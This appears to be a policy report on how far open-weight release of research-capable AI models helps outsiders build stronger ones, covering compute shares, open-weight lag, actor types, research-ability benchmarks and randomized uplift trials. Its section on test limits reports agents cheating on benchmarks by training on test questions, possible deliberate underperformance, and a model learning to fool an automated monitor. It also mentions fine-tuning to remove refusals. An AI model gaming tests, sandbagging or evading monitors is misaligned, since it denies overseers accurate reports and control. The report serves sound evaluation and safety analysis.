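How quickly a small developer can catch up depends heavily on how fast training methods become more efficient at small scale. With 1% of a leader's training compute, it needs methods 100 times as efficient to train an equally capable model from scratch. If efficiency triples every year at every scale, this takes about four years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency at small scale grows only 1.5 times a year, and at that rate it takes about 11 years. A developer that starts from released weights can skip much of this wait.

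The evidence for scale dependence has limits. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, sensitive to how the LSTM would have performed at sizes nobody tested. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning (training a model on scored attempts at tasks) and most other techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Someone who downloaded a model would probably start with those techniques.

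### Smaller experiments and better ideas

People who doubt that compute will hold back automated research make two main arguments. The first is that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If those experiments remain informative, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of labour.

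A sceptic can answer that experiments have to grow as the models do. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the latest model, they can run a thousand times as many, but the number stops growing after that. To avoid the bottleneck permanently, they would have to keep shrinking the experiments relative to the models they want to build. A one-time saving is still very useful to a small developer, because it allows experiments that would otherwise take more computing power than the developer has.

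Forethought also argues from the previous ten years, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of large experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument. If much of the measured progress came from using existing methods at larger scales, it could have continued even while researchers found fewer new ideas.

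Cunningham and colleagues offer a better reply. They consider an extreme case where better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute, so progress stops when compute stops growing. But they point out that companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. Researchers who expected a fixed number of chips would look for different methods, as academic groups already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many good small-scale methods remain undiscovered, since the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to look.

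The other main reply is that researchers with better ideas waste less compute. A skilled researcher chooses more promising experiments, designs them better and stops failing ones early. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers in which the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

This reply depends on the quality of the labour. Every copy of a downloaded model has the same abilities, so running more copies doesn't necessarily produce better ideas. METR tested this by having AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. If the released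 model behaves the same way, thousands of copies will soon run out of good ideas. But anyone whose model can choose experiments well has much less need for extra chips.

### Gaining labour without gaining hardware

Suppose a leading company and a small developer run the same model, AI does almost all the research at both, and the small developer has 1% of the leader's chips. Each divides its chips optimally between AI researchers and experiments. In the production function, 1% of both inputs gives 1% of the output, so the small developer produces 1% as much research as the leader, whatever the value of s. The real figure would probably be lower, because the leader also has human experts and may have a better model that it hasn't released.

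That could still be a large improvement for the small developer. If it had 1% of the leader's compute but only 0.1% of its labour before the release, and s is 0.5, its research output was about 0.2% of the leader's. The release raises that output roughly fivefold. If s is 2, the rise would be only a little over twofold, because the developer's compute was already making up for some of the missing labour. A low elasticity therefore limits what a developer can achieve with few chips, but it also makes a released model more valuable to anyone who has chips and lacks researchers.

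A smaller research output also means slower progress. If the leader's first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, a developer with the same methods and 1% of the research output needs 100 months when λ is 1. If the leader's researchers duplicate much of each other's work, so that λ is, say, 0.5, the smaller developer needs ten months. It is slower even if returns are high enough for progress to accelerate on its own, since the early doublings still take a long time. A developer with older methods would move faster, because it has easier improvements left to make and can copy some from published research.

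Under these equations, a developer with few chips is unlikely to overtake the leading companies by downloading a model, but it wouldn't need to overtake them to build something dangerous. If the released model is close to a dangerous capability, 1% of a leader's research output might be enough to reach it. If that capability is several generations away, the developer would probably need many years or a lot more hardware.

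## Which actors could build a stronger model

People who download the weights differ enormously in their ability to build a stronger model, although the claim treats all of them as gaining the means to do so. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing possible attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The scheme covers cyberattacks and biological and similar weapons. It also suits AI research, although computing power, which is part of infrastructure, matters far more there than the rest.

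### Who has the computing power

The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of its capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated this mainly from satellite images. They estimated how much heat the visible cooling units could remove, and from that the power available to the computers inside. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that about 113,000 of its Ascend chips were running there in November 2026, equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

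Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. But a developer can use only the chips in its own project, so national totals can be misleading. According to older figures in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the accompanying scenario, China has only 15% of the world total, but a single national project gets 10% of the world total, at least as large a share as OpenAI had.

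Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that this capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. An actor that buys no new chips therefore loses about 70% of its share every year.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. It determines when outsiders can download a given level of research ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since closed models first reached the scores of new open-weight ones. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

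Most other estimates are longer. Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year, which Bengio and colleagues repeat in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The cyber estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Barry, mentioned earlier, fall between four and seven months.

The choice of test explains some of the difference. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, tracked how far open models lagged on a popular index of general ability and found that the lag had been shrinking since mid-2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026, when Raschka still found a gap of three months. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

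Old tests can also make the gap look smaller than it is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the leading models score close to full marks, they have little room to improve, so the followers can catch up in score without catching up in ability.

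Some estimates compare different things. TIME quotes an Epoch AI average of seven months, but that is the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, whether or not their weights are public. An average over several years will also differ from the lag of the best open-weight model on a given day. Comparisons with released models leave out the models that leading companies keep for internal use, so the lag behind those companies' best models is longer than any of these figures.

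If the lag stays between three months and a year, open-weight models will match the general ability of late-2026 closed models sometime in 2027. Matching their research ability could take longer, since none of these estimates measures it directly.

### How better methods help followers and leaders

Developers with much less computing power lag by only months, partly because methods keep improving and others can copy them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more actors can train a model of a given capability, because it takes less computing power. The performance effect is that each actor can train a better model with the computing power it already has. Leaders benefit from the performance effect too, and because they have the most chips, they will usually reach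 new capabilities first.

In the previous section's example, methods become three times as efficient each year, so a developer with 1% of the leader's computing power needs about 4.2 years (ln(100)/ln(3)) to match the leader's current model. If methods improve twice as fast, efficiency rises ninefold a year and the wait drops to 2.1 years. By then the leader will have a stronger model and will still have 100 times as many chips to use with the same methods.

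This example assumes that neither developer buys more chips. If both instead expand their computing power at the worldwide rate of 3.3 times a year, the waits fall to about 2.0 and 1.4 years. For a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power, the same calculation at the normal pace gives a wait of about ten months. That is close to the six-to-nine-month lead that Wang's Freedom Frequency essay gives American labs over Chinese ones. The match may be partly coincidence, since no Chinese company has all of China's chips and some have learned directly from American models.

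All of these figures assume that the methods spread from the leader to followers. METR's estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled applies only to Anthropic. If a leader keeps its improvements secret, the follower in the first example still waits 4.2 years, while the leader advances twice as fast. Methods that help mainly at large scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues identified, would make the wait even longer.

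### What spreads without a release

Published papers carry many methods from one developer to the next. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave a US House committee the example of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Z.ai and other labs adopted. (Sparse attention saves computing power by having a model process only selected parts of a long text at each step.)

Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. According to Wang, many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, more computing power and the company of other talented researchers. This mostly helps the leading companies, though people who leave one can take its methods elsewhere.

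Followers can also train their own models on a closed model's outputs, which is known as distillation. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". TIME says only that distillation might partly explain how competitive Chinese models are.

A company that hosts its model can try to stop others from distilling it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, reports that the US government and American labs moved in November to block distillation, along with smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented just outside China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Nobody can prevent distillation from a model whose weights are public. But the best hosted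 models are usually stronger than any that can be downloaded, so they are more useful to distill from as long as outsiders have access to them.

Hosted models can also do the research, and OpenAI's framework requires no special safeguard against this at its High level. An actor that can pay for such a model already has access to research labour, probably better than an open-weight model could supply. This considerably reduces the marginal risk of a release. However, a release still lets people do research that no provider can see or interrupt, and retrain the model that does it. This may matter little to an ordinary company, but it would matter to a criminal group or a state that expects to lose access to hosted models.

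### Companies and states

A second-tier AI company already has engineers, data, working training code and many chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If those chips perform like Huawei's 910C, which Cottier and Bye rate at about three-quarters of an H100, the cluster has about 3% of Colossus 2's capacity.

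Such a company is the clearest case of an actor that could build a stronger model than the one it downloaded. A competitor's release can save it months of work. By Raschka's figures, Amazon could have cut its lag from 177 days to 93 by building on Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the released model is also good at research, the company gains research labour for the next round of development, and it has enough chips to use much of that labour. It would still lack the leaders' unreleased models and their compute for experiments.

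A rich state that can buy chips freely might gain even more. It can pay for a data centre and its electricity, but frontier researchers are scarce, and most already have well-paid jobs. Under the production function in the previous section, a released model is worth most to an actor with plenty of chips and few researchers. The model could write the code, run experiments and keep the cluster working. The state would still need experienced people to choose research directions and manage a very large training run, tasks that leading companies have not yet handed over to AI.

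China, the main state under chip export controls, has strong AI companies and abundant energy but too few good chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Much of this gap comes from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly enough. Epoch AI finds that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

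More research labour is less useful to a country in this position. However, a foreign model's weights would give it something export controls aim to deny, the results of a training run it might not have been able to carry out. This matters less at the moment because China already makes most of the best open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An American release would have to be clearly better than these to add much. Chinese releases are also available to American companies, which have far more chips to use them with.

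### Universities, criminal groups and individuals

A university group typically has skilled researchers and very little computing power. A group with 100 H100s has about one eleven-thousandth of the computing power of Colossus 2. If methods improve threefold a year and the group gets no new chips, it would need about eight and a half years to catch up with a developer that uses all of Colossus 2 today. A released model could do much of the group's programming and let it try more ideas on small models. The group still couldn't check whether most of those ideas work at large scale, but a company with more chips could do so if the group published them.

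In METR's NanoGPT test, the AI agents made most of their progress within the first few thousand dollars of spending per run, which gives some idea of what a research loop can achieve on a university budget. Kapoor and colleagues' estimate for training Llama 2 implies a cloud price of about $1.80 per processor hour. At that price, $5,000 rents eight processors for two weeks, which many university groups and some individuals can afford.

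So the early gains that take few resources are widely available. But NanoGPT is tiny, and an agent can easily measure whether it has made training faster. Making a small model train faster is also much easier than building a model better than the agent itself.

Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, says that only the frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, use thousands of agents at once. Free weights do little to help other organisations run research loops at that scale, because most of the cost of running thousands of agents is the cost of chips.

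A criminal group may have money to rent chips, but it probably has no AI researchers and little interest in a project that takes years to pay off. It also doesn't need a better general-purpose model. A research-capable model could help it remove refusals and fine-tune for fraud or hacking, which currently takes some expertise. The fine-tuned model might be better than the original at that one task, but the group would still lack the staff and computing power to improve the model's general abilities by much.

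An individual could do the same on a smaller scale, with a rented machine and a few weeks of spare time. Neither could pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a new leading model. The words "every actor" are therefore reasonable for small or specialised improvements, but wrong for models that are stronger in general, which only companies and states with very large numbers of chips can build.

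### Whether outsiders need to lead

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post from 24 November by someone who works at a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the urgent danger is recursive self-improvement at the leading companies. A central reason is that smaller labs do not have enough chips for the research and training that self-improvement would take. danielms also says that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough to improve themselves and cannot work independently for long enough, and that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead in AI research, with the gap probably widening. danielms wants governments to stop frontier development, and says this does not require a ban on open weights.

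The argument about computing power is strong, at least for recursive self-improvement. The one about current models may not hold for long, since Cloutier and colleagues already consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks shows no sign of a widening gap, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. METR's finding of faster progress inside Anthropic is better evidence for a widening gap, because the gap with internal models could grow even if the gap between public models stays the same.

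Even if danielms is right on all of these points, an outsider could still do harm with a dangerous capability it reached two years after the leader. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that some capabilities, particularly biological ones, will be just as deadly in 2035 as they are today, and that later progress may not undo their spread.

A delay is still valuable if defenders use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are aligned and open ones are dangerous, a lead of about six months gives the closed models time to warn people and help them prepare. The argument is most convincing for software flaws, which a company can often fix within six months. Preparing for a new pathogen could take much longer.

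The time defenders have depends largely on whether methods spread. In the earlier example with growing chip supplies, doubling the pace of progress cuts the follower's delay from 2.0 to 1.4 years if everyone shares the new methods. If the leader keeps them secret, the delay grows, which strengthens danielms's argument. Releasing a research-capable model works against that secrecy because it helps outsiders with enough chips rediscover methods the leader has not published.

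## Testing a model's research ability before release

A developer considering an open release has to judge the model's research ability while the weights are still private. The usual method is to give the model research tasks with measurable results and compare its work with what people have achieved on the same tasks. The model works as an agent, using software that lets it write and run code, read files and keep notes, so each score measures the model and this software together.

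### Timed problems, reproduced papers and time horizons

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems. In one, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

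PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce existing research. The agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and writes code from scratch to repeat its experiments. A second model then checks whether the code implements the paper's methods, whether it runs, and whether the results match. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. Repeating a known result is easier than finding a new one, but the skill matters for open release because developers who are behind catch up largely by rebuilding published methods.

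To measure a model's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take on each of many tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model completes nearly all the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take two hours, and almost none that take two days. Its time horizon is two hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

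*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, calculates that horizons were doubling about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as METR's earlier estimate. If that pace has continued, an open-weight model with the 93-day lag Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro would have a little over half the leading closed model's horizon. This estimate is rough because Raschka's lag is for general ability, while the horizon tasks are all coding tasks. Commenters on the post pointed out that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time had recently grown more slowly. That stricter figure may be more relevant to a research loop, where one unnoticed mistake can spoil many later experiments.

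### Speeding up a small training run

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests whether an AI agent can reproduce improvements from the contest. The agent receives the code for one record and has to reproduce the change that led to the next, with hints that range from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. One record, for example, came from switching to a newly released code library, which made training 30% faster. The agent's score is the share of the human speedup that it recovers. When the benchmark was published, leading models struggled even with detailed hints.

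A newer test gives no hints. In August 2026, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power for AI, reported 153 runs with 18 models. The agents had to reduce the number of training steps the small model needs, starting from 3,290. The human record was 2,600. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. To claim an improvement, it had to train the model eight times and beat the target on average by a margin unlikely to be due to luck.

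The table shows how much of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps some of the models closed. It uses the step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists every model's best run.

| Model | Weights | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by end of run | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | closed | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | closed | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
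| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's tools | open | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi's own tools | open | 22% | 46% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 13% | 20% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 12% | 12% | 1.1 |

Kimi K3 finished third among the 18 models, behind two from Anthropic. The final scores are not a fair ranking because Prime Intellect usually started several runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising after a day. After 24 hours, Kimi K3 was in fifth place. Results also vary a lot from run to run, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

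### Improving a base model on a fixed budget

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI agent can do the work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. It has to find its own training data and write its own code. The test pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, which include mathematics, programming and medical advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

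In one run, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model, Gemma-3-4B, at writing short Python functions. Before training, Gemma solved none of the first 20 problems Opus tested it on. Opus downloaded about 200,000 training examples, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and began training. The job ran out of time almost six hours later. With four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and repaired a missing configuration file, and Gemma scored 29%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37%. The run cost $4.62, excluding the chip.

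The overall score is a weighted average across the seven benchmarks. Each weight is proportional to 1/(s_official − s_base), where s_official is the score of the official versions, trained by the models' own developers, and s_base is the score of the untrained models. Benchmarks on which the developers' training brought smaller gains therefore count for more. The untrained models average 7.5%. The official versions average 51.1%, which serves as the human comparison, although the developers used far more computing power and were training general assistants, while an agent concentrates on one benchmark at a time.

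In March 2026 the best agent, Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 13.9%, and GLM-4.7 did no better than the untrained models. The untrained models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so part of even the top score came from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

By November the open-weight models had nearly caught up on this test. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists 31.7% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 32.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both using Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2% with OpenAI's own tools. Part of the earlier gap may have come from differences in tools. In March the open-weight models ran on OpenCode, a general-purpose program, and one OpenAI model scored less than half as high on OpenCode as it did with OpenAI's software. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those in the November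 comparison.

### What others can add after release

After an open release, other people decide which tools the model uses, how long it runs and whether to train it further, so the developer has to test it with the improvements those people might make.

Better tools alone can greatly improve a model's research performance. *TrainExplorer* describes a system in which agents propose a training method, build it and criticise the results. The system gives them a library of more than 300 papers so they don't just keep adjusting their first idea, and it changes one part of the training process at a time so they can tell which change helped. With this system, GLM-5.2's score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, above GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing its weights. A developer who had tested GLM-5.2 only with standard tools would have ranked it below GPT-5.6 Sol.

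More running time also raises scores. In the speedrun table, Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol all roughly doubled their 24-hour scores when they had longer. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's own version of this test for GPT-5.6 Sol used a single H100 for less than a day. A short test is cheap to repeat, but it can miss much of what a user could get by running the model for longer. The extra time isn't expensive. Kimi K3's 3.6-day run used about 690 chip-hours, which would cost around $2,000 at the rental prices Rank and colleagues give for the older H100, plus the cost of running Kimi K3.

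### The gpt-oss assessment

The main precedent for testing a model after further training is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier open-weight releases because developers had tested only the published version of each model. They trained gpt-oss further to stop it refusing requests and to make it perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build an equally capable model from scratch.

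OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports on whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to OpenAI's High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even robust fine-tuning with the company's own training software did not bring the model to that level. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, an existing open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues did not give existing models the same further training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

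Wallace and colleagues left research ability out of the further training because they judged that gpt-oss was not close to the High level for self-improvement and that modest extra training was unlikely to make it much better at such tasks. That judgement was reasonable in August 2025, when closed models were also well below High, but it would be much harder to defend for an open-weight model released now. They briefly tried better tools for cybersecurity and found little benefit, whereas *TrainExplorer* shows a clear benefit from better tools in AI research.

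According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR advised OpenAI on the assessment and published a summary of its advice. It also ran its own capability tests on gpt-oss-120b. Outside review is particularly useful for a worst-case study because the developer chooses both the imagined attacker and the tests, and may have a commercial reason to release the model.

A similar study of research ability would need different assumptions. A budget of a few million dollars is generous for a criminal group that wants help with biology, but small for a state or a second-tier AI company that wants to build a stronger model. Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker's resources before they test, much as medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial. For AI research, the most important resources would probably be chips, the quality of the actor's tools and the time it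 is willing to spend.

### Using the developer's own research as evidence

Google treats the acceleration of its own research as evidence because it does not expect other groups to put in significantly more effort. It also uses benchmarks, but this evidence has the advantage of including parts of research that are hard to turn into a test, such as deciding which projects to drop.

Google bases this expectation on being a frontier company, which most developers of open-weight models are not. A smaller developer might see little benefit from its own model because it lacks the chips to run the experiments the model proposes. In the production function from earlier, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a model that multiplied research labour by ten would raise the developer's research output 1.8-fold. It would raise output 5.5-fold at an organisation that started with the same amount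 of labour but ten times the chips. The developer could therefore measure its own gain correctly and still badly underestimate how much the model would help organisations with more chips.

Outsiders have already got better results from open-weight models than the developers might have expected. *TrainExplorer* came from Alibaba and several institutions in Beijing, not from Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also did better in the speedrun, and in less time, with Prime Intellect's tools than with Kimi's own, though a single pair of runs on such a noisy test is weak evidence.

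The leading companies could probably make the best use of a released model, but they already have stronger models and would gain little from it. A small developer's own tests mainly fail to show what the model would do for organisations that have more chips than the developer and no better model, such as a rich state or a large company new to AI. The developer could ask a better-equipped laboratory to try the model first, or give a few internal projects far more computing power than its researchers normally get.

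A frontier company that releases one of its weaker models may have hardly any experience of doing research with it, because its staff use a stronger one. But if the stronger model has not accelerated the company's research much, the weaker one is unlikely to do so for a company of similar size.

### What the scores can miss

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation applies strongly to tests of research ability, because a low score may only mean that the testers used poor tools or stopped too early.

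High scores become less informative as tests get too easy. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons take people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 leading models could complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones. PostTrainBench includes seven benchmarks, and scores on the one that tests whether models call software functions correctly are nearly at the maximum. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained average 94% on it, compared with 85% for the official versions. A developer can conclude from a score this high that a model has at least that much ability, but can't tell how much more it has.

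A test is contaminated when the model has seen the answers, either in its training data or online. The nanogpt speedrun's winning code is public, and so are most of the papers behind it. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each beat the best human result at the time, 2,990 steps. They could see the human records, and they used about 14,000 chip-hours on roughly 10,000 runs. In an August test, GPT-5.5 ran for about a day without internet access and got no lower than 3,234 steps. It is unknown how much of the difference came from the public records and how much from the extra computing power.

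Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new methods in the August runs, and all the successful ideas resembled published ones. This may not matter much for a release decision, because a developer trying to catch up benefits greatly from a model that knows the literature and applies it well. Contamination is more serious when testing whether the model could take research beyond published work.

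Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. Rank and colleagues caught some of them training on the test questions or submitting a finished model downloaded from the internet, and gave these runs the untrained model's score. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform, and a user who later fine-tuned the published weights might bring out the hidden ability. Reading the model's written reasoning should help to detect such underperformance. In METR's 2025 experiments, models that were trying to hide what they were working on nearly always wrote down their plan. But METR also found that a small model trained directly against an automated monitor could learn to fool it. Another check is to train the model on research tasks before testing it, as Wallace and colleagues did for biology and cybersecurity, because this training rewards the model for showing what it can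 do.

The largest gap in these tests is the choice of what to study, because in every test described here someone else has picked the problem and provided a way to measure success. Of Toner and colleagues' four levels, the tests cover engineering and experiments well, ideas to some extent, and strategy hardly at all. The speedrun does require some judgement. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models came up with similar ideas, and that the better ones ran their experiments more carefully. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or mistook their own coding errors for flaws in the idea. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the training recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried combining pairs of changes that had each made results worse separately, and found some that helped together.

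The speedrun set the goal of training NanoGPT faster, so the models did not have to judge whether that goal was worthwhile. Prime Intellect is not convinced that methods from the speedrun work at larger scale, although some do. For example, developers later used Muon, a training method that people invented during the speedrun, to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

A model's inability to choose good research problems is only partly reassuring, because many of the people who download it can do that themselves. Experienced researchers at a second-tier AI company know what they would try if they had more help, and a model that reliably carries out well-specified experiments might be enough help for them. Finding out how much it helps requires measuring people working with it, as randomized trials do.

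## Randomized trials of AI help for expert programmers and researchers

The tests in the previous section measure a model working alone. A developer considering an open release also needs to know how much more a skilled person gets done with the model's help. Asking users gives unreliable answers, because they can only guess how long a task would have taken without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is not much better, because the two groups probably also differ in skill and in the work they do.

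In a randomized trial, chance determines who gets the AI, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, other differences roughly even out, so the remaining difference is mostly the effect of the AI. Researchers report this effect with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Most of these trials measure how AI changes completion time. Uplift is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so it is 2 if the task takes half as long with AI and 0.8 if it takes 25% longer.

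### Early trials on small tasks

In Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues' *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Some had GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model that suggests code as the programmer types. Those with Copilot took 56% less time than the others, which made them about 2.3 times as fast.

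*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result is weak evidence about ordinary programming, because the task was very basic and probably resembled much of the model's training data, and because the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass. The paper also cites a 2024 trial at Google, by Paradis and colleagues, in which AI reduced the time for another artificial task by 21%.

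Other researchers studied real work and found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%. They measured output by counting lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (changes that a developer submits for review). All of these can go up without any increase in useful work. AI may write longer code that does the same thing, and a developer can split one change into several. A trial avoids this problem if the developers define their tasks before they know which ones they may use AI for.

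### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and had them record their screens. The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

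The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Those 136 tasks took 19% longer than the rest, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%. The 19% figure corrects for the tasks with AI allowed happening to be somewhat harder, based on the developers' forecasts.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with the 34 economists predicting a reduction of 39% and the 54 machine-learning experts 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

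The screen recordings show that with AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Because the trial had only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain and could have been close to zero. But a large speedup in this setting is very hard to reconcile with the data. The trial is also strong evidence that experienced people can use AI for months and still misjudge whether it saves them time.

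### Why the results differed

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the rest. The developers overestimated how useful AI would be. They also knew their projects so well that AI had less to offer, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The AI did worse in large, complex projects and lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and developers often had to correct its code.

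Lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down by a similar amount to the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

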